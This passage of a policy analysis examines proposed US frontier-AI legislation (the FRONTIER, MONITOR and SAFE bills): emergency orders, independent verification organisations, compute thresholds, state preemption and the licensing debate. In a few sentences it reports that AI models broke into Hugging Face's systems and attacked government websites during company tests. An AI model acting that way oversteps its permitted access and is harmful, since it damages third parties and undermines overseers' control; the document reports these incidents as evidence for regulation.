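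A provisional order can keep a model off the market for at most 45 days. Keeping it off longer is harder, because the Secretary must first decide any appeal the developer has made within the department and then issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule. If both use all their time, the Secretary has five days left after the ruling to issue the final order. If the department misses that deadline, the model goes back on sale, and the bill forbids a second provisional order unless the facts have materially changed.

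A final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding based on the facts at that time, so the developer benefits whenever officials do nothing. Keeping a dangerous model off the market for five years would take 20 written findings. If each independently had a 95% chance of being made, the chance of getting all 20 would be 0.95^20, or 36%. The 90-day limit works much better for a danger that passes quickly, such as a software flaw the developer can fix, than for a model that permanently makes biological weapons easier to build.

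The burden of proof is a limited check on the Secretary. At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the Secretary or an officer the Secretary picks also decides the case. A federal court can overturn a final order only if the order is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A Secretary determined to enforce an order would therefore probably win most cases. The 90-day limit would matter more under a reluctant Secretary, who could let an order lapse without defending the decision in public.

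The July bill would also restrict the kind of informal control the administration used in June. It would make the emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other action taken for that reason. Officials could still use export controls on other grounds, such as foreign policy, so the developer's protection would depend on the reason they give.

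Another bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, the two departments might dispute which was in charge.

### When delay costs the company

Under the MONITOR Act, by contrast, a model stays off the market until someone approves it. Suppose a new model would earn $30 million a day and officials need an extra 60 days to resolve a doubt about it. The delay would cost the developer $1.8 billion under MONITOR, giving it a strong reason to hand over whatever the officials want to see, whereas under the July FRONTIER text it would earn that money while they investigate.

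The regulator also finds it easier to refuse a new model, because nobody depends on it yet. The FCC had the same advantage when it rejected the Bell companies' first five applications.

The same $1.8 billion would pay for a lot of lobbying to speed up approvals, including reasonable-sounding requests for deadlines. The effect of a deadline depends largely on what happens when officials miss it. The safety gate that the Institute for Security and Technology examined would let a developer release its model if the Commerce Department's testing centre did not finish evaluating it in time. A company that disliked such a check could persuade Congress to keep the centre small and then wait for the deadline, without needing to get the check repealed. An approval law that is meant to last should treat a missed deadline as a refusal, or at least require a named official to sign the release.

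Approval also gives officials more opportunities to misuse their power. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The existing system has no published criteria. A statute could add them, along with a right to a reasoned decision and a prompt appeal. Without those safeguards, a developer that had annoyed the president might wait longer than its rivals and never find out why, much as ABC spent seven months defending its licences. An emergency order is harder to misuse this way because the Secretary has to name a specific catastrophic risk and put the evidence in writing.

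The SAFE draft combines the two methods. Government evaluators would test models before companies deployed them, including for internal use. The Secretary would also have "targeted emergency authority", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) from Rep. Jacobs's office. Covering internal use is important because models can cause harm before release, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems during tests.

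SAFE would go further than the other two bills by letting the Commerce Department's testing centre limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or how much computing power and other inputs go into them. The centre could also require specified levels of human oversight, in effect letting it ban fully automated AI research. This provision would probably cost the leading developers more than any other in the three bills, so Stigler's theory predicts that they would attack it first.

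### A failed assessment carries no penalty

The July FRONTIER text requires very large developers (more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years) to retain an IVO. At least every six months, the IVO would report on whether the developer's safety measures were good enough, meaning that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

That standard would loosen as AI became more valuable. Suppose a model might cause a disaster that does $10 trillion of harm, and its expected benefits are $300 billion. In the simplest comparison, the benefits outweigh the risk if the chance of disaster is below 3%. If the expected benefits grew to $1 trillion, that limit would rise to 10%. Under American nuclear law, by contrast, the regulator is not allowed to consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires.

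If the IVO finds the safety measures inadequate, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about the problem. The IVO gives its opinion on that answer within a week, and the developer must include the opinion in a report to the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs the scheme. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million per day of violation for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access or misreporting its findings, but none for failing the assessment or ignoring the recommended fixes. A developer could fail an assessment every six months for years and keep selling the model, unless the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk.

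A determined Under Secretary could partly close this gap. The Under Secretary has to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and review them every year, and could require every framework to include a promise to fix any problems the IVO finds. A developer that broke that promise could face the $1 million daily fine, which applies to developers that break their own frameworks. But a later Under Secretary could delete the requirement by the same process, without going to Congress. Hashim and colleagues say Trahan's revised version still has no binding federal safety standards.

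### Who chooses, pays and rechecks

The July bill lets each developer choose its own IVO. It does not specify who pays, but a company that retains a firm normally pays it. Anthropic's October draft explicitly allows developers to pay their evaluators, provided that the fee does not depend on the results. The July bill applies the same rule to a separate yearly audit of whether a developer has followed its own framework. This rule prevents crude bribery, but a strict auditor may still lose the next contract. In Gujarat, auditors filed many false reports of compliance for the factories that chose and paid them.

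The July bill does more about this problem than the White House accord. The Under Secretary would license only organisations that had shown their independence from the AI industry, and could write rules on conflicts of interest. Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not see a finding first and get it softened. State attorneys general could also request the reports. An IVO would have good reason to record its doubts, because the Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had reported the fault and the developer had failed to fix it.

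Revoking a licence would still be awkward, because if only three IVOs were licensed and one lost its licence, the other two might not have the staff to take over its clients. The bill also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits. To win, someone injured in an AI disaster would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

Under the July text, the Under Secretary may order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, but does not have to recheck any particular share of them. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on how independent the IVOs were and recommend changes. It is part of Congress, so the officials who license the IVOs do not control it. Its reports would be a useful warning that the system was weakening, but they would cover the market as a whole and include no tests of models. The bill does not stop a developer from replacing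 a strict IVO with a more lenient one, though the Under Secretary could probably write a rule against it.

SAFE places government evaluators inside the companies, so developers don't choose their own monitors. This resembles the use of resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and it suits a market with few developers. A president, though not a developer, could dismiss these evaluators, and the Commerce Department would have to compete for specialists with the companies being inspected. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff also favoured monitors inside AI companies, so long as they were truly independent, but his own bill relies on IVOs.

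Employees can also act as monitors. The June draft protected AI workers who reported dangers, but the July bill dropped those protections. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that employees could still send a confidential report to the Under Secretary, but their employer could then fire them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* makes a similar objection. Protecting employees would cost the government very little, and they are often the first to know when a company has skipped a test.

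### The regulator's rank and money

Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that every other under secretary of commerce is appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. It attributes the difference to a drafting quirk, since the June draft gave similar duties to a director appointed by the Secretary. The Under Secretary would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before issuing an emergency order but could ignore the advice.

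Protection from dismissal might not help much, because President Trump removed a nuclear commissioner in 2025 without giving a specific reason. Senate confirmation would be more useful because senators could ask a nominee in public whether they intended to enforce the law, although delays in the Senate could leave the post empty.

The July bill does not authorise any money for the new office, and its registration fee covers only the cost of running the register. By contrast, according to FedScoop, the June draft authorised $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's testing centre for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, ten times what the centre receives now. That would only have permitted the spending, and Congress would still have had to provide the money each year. A separate bill to put the centre into law passed the House science committee on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI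 security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

If the regulator is funded yearly, Congress could quietly weaken it by halving its budget. The July bill could prevent this by extending its fee to cover the whole office's costs, much as Britain's nuclear regulator charges its licensees. Developers would then have a reason to complain about the size of the fee, but the regulator would be less exposed to federal budget disputes.

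### Start dates and end dates

The July bill has no overall sunset clause. Its emergency powers would take effect immediately, but developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks. The assessments would start a year after the Under Secretary first licensed an IVO with room to take on a client. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules but sets no deadline for granting a licence. An administration that disliked the assessments could therefore postpone them indefinitely by finding fault with every applicant.

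If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due that December. If the first IVO got its licence six months later, the duty to use an IVO would begin in the middle of 2029, under a different president. SAFE has a similar problem because most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If it passed on the same day, they would take effect on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before the next inauguration.

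Companies also find it easier to delay a duty that has not started, as happened with the EU's rules for high-risk uses. Defining terms can also cause delay. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, but four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Amodei's outline and the bills all rely on terms like "risky" or "dangerous" that someone will have to define.

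The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The companies wanted this override, and under the sunset clause they would have had to bargain for it again or lose it if Congress did nothing. The July bill made its override of state law permanent, though narrower, and put short time limits on emergency orders. The June arrangement was better for the durability of safety conditions, because an end date hurts whichever side has to persuade Congress or an official to act, and the developers can better afford the lobbying.

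### A threshold that can only rise

The July bill and a 2025 federal bill both keep the threshold of 10^26 computing operations from President Biden's order, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a fixed threshold misses more of the models it was meant to catch over time.

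If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the amount needed after t years is

10^26 / 3^t

A capability that takes 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 10^26 / 243 in 2031, or about 4 × 10^23, which is roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

The threefold rate is plausible but uncertain. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012 (range 5 to 14 months), a fall of nearly threefold a year. At a twofold yearly fall, the 2031 figure would be about 3 × 10^24, and at a fivefold fall about 3 × 10^22. Both figures, like the threefold one, are far below the threshold. The bill helpfully counts computing used to refine a model after its first training, but it leaves out the extra computing a model can use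 while working on an answer.

The leading developers would probably stay above the threshold, because they keep training larger models. But by 2031 a much smaller company might build a model as dangerous as the most capable models of 2026 while staying below the threshold, and so have no obligations to the regulator. Even the emergency orders would not cover it, since they apply only to frontier developers.

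The Under Secretary could not fix this, because the July text allows the Under Secretary to "increase" the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not to lower them. It requires a review every two years of whether an increase is warranted. The Under Secretary must also take account of improvements in efficiency, even though these would nearly always be a reason to lower the computing threshold.

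The spending thresholds drift the other way, because inflation would gradually bring smaller companies under the law. At 3% inflation, $1 billion in 2056 would buy what about $410 million buys today. The bill lets the Under Secretary relieve companies of this burden by raising the thresholds, but gives no power to correct drift that exposes the public to risk.

This asymmetry is defensible because a regulator that could lower the threshold at will might burden university laboratories and start-ups, and large developers might encourage it to do so. A better rule would let the regulator lower the threshold after public notice, based on evidence that a smaller model had reached a defined dangerous capability.

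### State law as a backstop

The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. The ban covers any requirement to get approval before releasing a model, so states also could not set up their own licensing systems to guard against catastrophic risks. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and decide which systems their own agencies buy.

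The bill sets no start date for its override of state law, so the override would apply as soon as the bill became law. Developers would have up to a year to publish a federal safety framework. On the sponsors' reading, California's duty to publish and follow a framework would end before the federal duty began.

State law makes a safety condition more durable because a company has to defeat it in more than one place. Suppose a federal condition has a 3% chance of ending each year and a similar state condition has a 5% chance. Over thirty years, the federal one has a 40% chance of surviving and the state one 21%. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one survives is

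1 − (0.60 × 0.79) = 53%.

The gain is smaller than it looks because the same companies lobby both the state and federal governments, and Congress could later override the state law. Similarly, hydropower licences are stronger because other agencies set conditions that the licensing body cannot overrule.

For a state that has lost its own powers, the worst outcome is a federal law that stays in force but that nobody enforces. Repeal would be less harmful because it would also remove the override. Under the July bill, if the Under Secretary never licensed an IVO, very large developers would never have to undergo the federal assessments, yet Illinois could not require its own outside evaluations. A court could create the same gap by striking down the federal duties and leaving the override in place, particularly if federal officials declined to defend those duties, as the FCC did with two of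 Charter's merger conditions. *Congress moves at tech pace* raises a similar worry.

The July text gives states a partial substitute by letting their attorneys general sue developers under the federal law. But if the federal government brought its own case over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait, and a lenient federal outcome might end it.

The revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR and SAFE all leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what’s politically acceptable". This is partly because the earlier override of state laws was unpopular with the people whose votes its sponsors needed. Roll Call reported that it had brought Trahan significant pushback. Obernolte, whose office had promoted the July bill as a national framework, is no longer formally a sponsor, so Trahan has less need to offer such a framework. The November elections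 also gave Democrats 30 of the 50 governorships and several more state attorneys general, which makes the party less willing to limit what states can do.

The idea has some Republican support too. Maloy, SAFE's Republican sponsor, said her bill "leaves room for Utah and other states" to write their own safeguards. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling".

Developers understandably dislike having to meet several sets of rules, and relief from them is one of the few things Congress can offer in return for a strict federal law. Congress gives up that offer if it leaves state laws alone. Anthropic's October draft would also have overridden some state laws. If a compromise is needed to pass a bill, Congress could return to the temporary override in the June draft and delay it until the federal assessments had begun, which would give developers a reason to want the first IVO licensed quickly.

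## How far the older industries are a guide to AI

Much of what the bills in Congress propose, such as emergency orders and resident inspectors, comes from the regulation of older industries. AI developers differ from broadcasters, water companies and nuclear operators in several ways that could affect how long a safety condition lasts. Some critics also doubt that governments should license AI developers at all.

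### What the state can withhold

A television station cannot broadcast without a frequency, and only the state can assign one. A frontier AI developer buys its chips and electricity from private companies and reaches its customers over the internet, so to get similar leverage the state has to block something the developer could otherwise obtain.

In 2026 the US government used two kinds of leverage against Anthropic. In February the Pentagon demanded that the company authorise "all lawful uses" of its models on classified data. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its models, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Lee on Constitutional Rights for Frontier AI Companies* (2026). The company then sued. In June the government turned to export controls. Anthropic decided that it could comply only by shutting down two models for everyone, and they stayed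 offline for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Control over market access seems to give the government much stronger leverage than its contracts do.

Chips may be AI's closest equivalent to a radio frequency, because frontier training needs so many of them. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that governments turned to controlling hardware exports because software is so hard to track, though some companies have altered their products to escape the controls. Microsoft has proposed licensing the data centres that host large models as well as the models themselves. Like a dam and unlike software, a data centre is hard to hide and can't be moved abroad.

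Open-weight models, which anyone can download, weaken this leverage. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate that what the public can get is a few months behind the frontier at most. If they are right, refusing a licence delays the spread of a capability by only a few months, and the refused company can point to a free model that does much the same. ITV won lower quotas when its frequencies lost their value, and as free models improve, a licensed AI developer could argue for looser conditions on the same grounds.

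Approving each new model separately would let the regulator keep some leverage, as state-by-state approval did with the Bell companies. This would work as long as customers wanted the newest models and the best of them were not free.

### Harm and quiet years

Conditions that prevent a catastrophe ought to have stronger public support than conditions on broadcasters, because everyone would notice a catastrophe, while viewers may never notice that a station has stopped making programmes about local politics. But a condition against rare disasters costs money every year, and in most years no disaster happens.

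A long period without a disaster is weak evidence that a safety condition works. Suppose a condition would cut the annual chance of a disaster from 2% to 1% if it worked. The chance of thirty years without a disaster would be 0.99^30, or 74%, if the condition worked and 0.98^30, or 55%, if it did nothing. Someone who began by giving even odds that the condition worked would be only 58% confident of it after those thirty years. A lobbyist could cite the same record as proof that the condition was unnecessary.

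In 2010 the announcement of a synthetic life form led to a congressional hearing and warnings that amateurs would build biological weapons. The predicted disasters did not happen, and the alarm died down. Guha and colleagues use this episode to warn against overreacting to AI, but it also suggests that support for a precaution may not last long without an accident.

There is little direct evidence on whether rules erode faster in years without a serious accident, and the statistical studies of laws and agencies don't settle the question. Encouragingly, many of the American nuclear safety conditions added after Three Mile Island survived for decades, even though the United States had no other serious nuclear accident in that time.

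AI has already had safety incidents. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes company experiments that led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. It also cites a report that the companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Frequent small failures could keep politicians interested in rules on hacking and on isolating models during tests. But decades might pass without an incident that reminds them why models are tested for biological-weapons risk. Even after an attack, investigators might not be able to tell whether a model had helped.

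### Foreign competitors

AI developers face Chinese competition that a water company in London does not, so they can argue that any rule that slows them down helps China. This argument has already had some success. According to the Hoover Institution, the Trump administration replaced President Biden's order with a "light touch" approach that put innovation and American competitiveness first. The president also withdrew a more ambitious draft of the June 2026 order before signing a milder one.

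American AI companies face real competition from China. Lawfare reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. The figure leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so it overstates China's share of the whole market. Lawfare argues that American attempts to deny China access may have sped up Chinese progress by forcing China to build its own cheaper models, which it then gave away.

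In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) calls the China argument a "canard". One reason to discount it is that a licence condition can apply to every model sold in the United States, wherever the developer is based. The condition would then not disadvantage American companies at home, although it could still slow them down abroad and would not stop people from downloading a foreign model.

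Rivalry with China could also help some conditions last. In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI executives were privately warning Washington that Chinese companies were using American models to train their own, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026). Officials who worry about this have more reason to keep rules that make models harder to copy or steal than to keep rules that delay releases for safety tests, so security conditions will probably outlast testing conditions.

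### Constitutional challenges

The *Red Lion* ruling relied on the scarcity of frequencies. AI developers don't use a public frequency, so they may have a free-speech argument that broadcasters lacked. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require official permission before publication, and a developer could argue that releasing a model is a form of publication.

Encryption is a worrying precedent for supporters of AI licences. The federal government put export controls on encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount, court rulings and executive decisions eventually loosened the restrictions. Courts could also end an AI licence, even if Congress and the regulator both wanted to keep it.

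*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that the First Amendment may protect some algorithms and outputs but that this "does not foreclose regulation". It also advises the government to define when a developer gains a legal interest in its model, because the right to fair procedure depends on that interest. For example, if a licence clearly allowed only a trial release, the developer would have a weaker claim to a full hearing before the regulator ended the trial.

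No American statute requires a licence to release an AI model within the country, so the courts have not yet ruled on one. xAI, which develops the Grok models, brought the nearest cases. It challenged a California law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data, and a district court refused to suspend the law. California has asked a federal appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

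xAI also sued over a Minnesota law that bans AI tools that generate nude images from ordinary photographs and sets a penalty of $500,000 per violation. On 4 September a judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue. xAI appealed (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). Neither case concerns a safety test. A duty to report test results is probably easier to defend in court than a ban on release, because courts usually give governments more freedom to make businesses disclose facts than to stop them from publishing.

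Constitutional rights may also help keep a licence condition to its original purpose. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says before they allow its release, and it wants Congress to guarantee companies access to the courts. On 27 August a California district court ruled for Anthropic in one of its two lawsuits over the government's retaliation, and another court later ruled for ABC in the licence dispute. The law professor Thomas Lee argues against giving AI companies constitutional rights in government contracts. Even if courts accepted his argument, a company could still have a case if officials had threatened its licence for political reasons.

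### Is thirty years the right test?

A dam lasts for generations, so it makes sense to ask whether its licence conditions do too. But if most of the danger from AI arises in the next five years, a condition that lasts six may be enough. Its start date would then matter more than its end date. A duty that takes effect 18 months after Congress passes the law leaves 30% of a five-year period uncovered, but only 5% of a thirty-year one.

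Narayanan and Kapoor expect a slower transition. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They think AI's economic effects will take time because companies must first build products and change how they work. On that view, decades are the right timescale for judging whether licence conditions last. Even if AI changes quickly, the danger might remain, because later models could be more capable and more people could build them.

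A licence condition can also remain in force long after it has stopped restricting any particular capability. In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that the cost of training an image-recognition model to a fixed standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year (AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*). At that rate, the cost of training a $100 million model would fall to $1 million in about eight and a half years. If costs fell threefold a year, the same drop would take just over four years.

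A licensing system could therefore stay in force for thirty years, always covering the newest models, while keeping each capability from the public for only a few years. That delay is useful if others use it to prepare. Hospitals could repair their software, and companies that make DNA to order could start screening orders. If nobody prepared, the safety condition would do little good even though it survived.

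### The argument over licensing itself

In 2023 Sam Altman asked Congress for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* replied that licensing alone would not be enough, particularly if it covered only the largest efforts.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the fullest early case for licensing. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper proposed licensing as one option, only for the highest-risk AI and only if other methods seemed inadequate. It added that requiring a licence to release a model might come too late, since someone could steal the model or the developer could use it internally before then. The Hugging Face incident supports this concern.

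They also warned that a regulator with too few experts would depend on the companies for information and might be captured by them, and that regulation could strengthen the largest firms. They suggested rotating the regulator's staff, making officials wait before joining a company they had regulated, and helping smaller developers with compliance costs.

Kapoor and Narayanan argued in 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. Malicious developers would ignore it, and catching them would require intrusive surveillance of data centres and close international cooperation. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open models at the time, had cost less than $1 million to train. Licensing might delay malicious developers by a few years, but it would also leave fewer companies making advanced models. If thousands of apps relied on the same model, attackers could exploit a single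 flaw in all of them.

They were largely right about how fast capabilities spread. But the controls of June 2026 showed that the government can make a large, law-abiding company withdraw a model almost at once. A licence is therefore more useful for preventing mistakes by leading developers than for stopping someone determined to evade it.

Guha and colleagues compared licensing with three other methods.

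| Method | What a developer must do | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish information about a model | Outsiders can examine it | Officials need expertise to verify it |
| Registration | Tell the government that a model exists | Officials know which models to follow | The criteria may miss the risky models |
| Licensing | Get approval first | Officials can stop a model before it does harm | Standards are hard to write, and companies may capture the regulator |
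| Auditing | Let someone check the model or the company | Officials can verify a company's claims | Good audits are expensive and need agreed standards |

Regulators cannot test a general-purpose AI model the way they crash-test a car, by imitating common accidents, because nobody knows everything that customers will use it for. Developers also update their models often, so a licensing law has to specify how large an update must be before it needs new approval. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* favours incident reporting and outside audits under government oversight, which would need a smaller increase in the government's capacity than licensing would.

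Audits have their own problems. When New York City required them for AI used in hiring, it twice delayed enforcement after receiving many comments and questions about what an audit had to cover.

Daniel Carpenter, co-editor of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, and Ezell conclude in *An FDA for AI?* that a simple copy of the American system for approving medicines would suit frontier AI badly. A medicine is a defined product that companies can test in patients for a defined purpose, but a frontier model is much harder to define.

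Some of the early advocates are now more cautious about detailed rules. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting with broad principles, overseeing companies closely, and adding more specific rules as knowledge improves. Principles are less likely to become outdated, but the history of broadcasting shows that officials can neglect a vague duty for decades and then use it for something else. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that a body able to update its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party, which will often be a developer.

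Kapoor and Narayanan still oppose licensing, but in their 2026 essay they accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. They also regard voluntary tests before release as a fairly mild step. They would rather invest in resilience, such as better security for hospitals and power grids and closer screening of DNA orders, because these measures work whichever model an attacker uses. But they acknowledge that American governments have been slow to pay for them. The benefits of resilience are also spread across many people, so its funding could erode over thirty years for the same reasons that a licence condition could.

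Ball (2025), writing with a co-author for the Carnegie Endowment, proposed regulating large AI developers as companies instead of licensing each model. A regulator could then examine a company's security and internal use of AI without having to decide which updates counted as new models. Ball, who later advised the Trump administration, has since described the administration's intervention over Mythos as "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

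OpenAI and Anthropic have moved in different directions. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would make developers submit to a government evaluation before release but would not let the evaluator block the model, which makes it weaker than the licence Altman asked for in 2023. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that eight days later Anthropic proposed a system in which the government could block or reverse a release. David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive wanted "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) argues in response that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry can restrain itself and argues that outside monitors achieve little unless the government can impose serious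 penalties.

### When companies defend the licence but not the test

Suppose a licensing law requires a safety test that costs each of five developers $200 million a year. The law also keeps out new rivals, which raises each developer's profits by $500 million a year before the cost of the test. Each developer is therefore $300 million a year better off with the law than without it, and would oppose repeal. It would gain another $200 million a year if it could keep the licence without the test, so it would praise licensing in public and lobby for an easier test.

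Guha and colleagues cite research linking lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state licenses health-care occupations. They also report that bringing a new medicine to the American market costs a median of $1.1 billion, which few newcomers can afford. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's proposal would act as a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to reach the frontier. In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan went further and argued that the campaign for AI licensing could itself be seen as regulatory capture.

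Licences that suit established firms can still protect the public. Some studies found that quality improved when states began to license previously unregulated health-care occupations. The history of drug approval is less reassuring. The typical review by the US Food and Drug Administration took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, but a standard application took about ten months in 2018. Researchers found that the agency may have saved some of that time by relying on weaker evidence. Faster reviews get useful drugs to patients sooner, but an approval system can remain in place while its standard of proof falls.

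Congress could write the law so that the licence requirement lapses if the test does. In the example, each company would then give up $500 million of protection to save $200 million. That would discourage developers from seeking open repeal, but they could still push for an easier test.

Free models make this kind of protection less valuable, because a licence cannot keep out a rival whose model anyone can download. Established developers would therefore gain more from a licensing law that also restricted open-weight models. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter urging Washington not to restrict them. More than 100 companies signed it, including Google and Microsoft, but Anthropic did not, according to the Internet Governance Project. Nvidia has a commercial interest, since it sells chips to almost anyone who trains or runs a model. There is also a safety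 argument for restrictions, because a developer cannot withdraw an open model after finding a fault. But a developer that wants tighter limits on open models and easier tests for itself is probably protecting its market.
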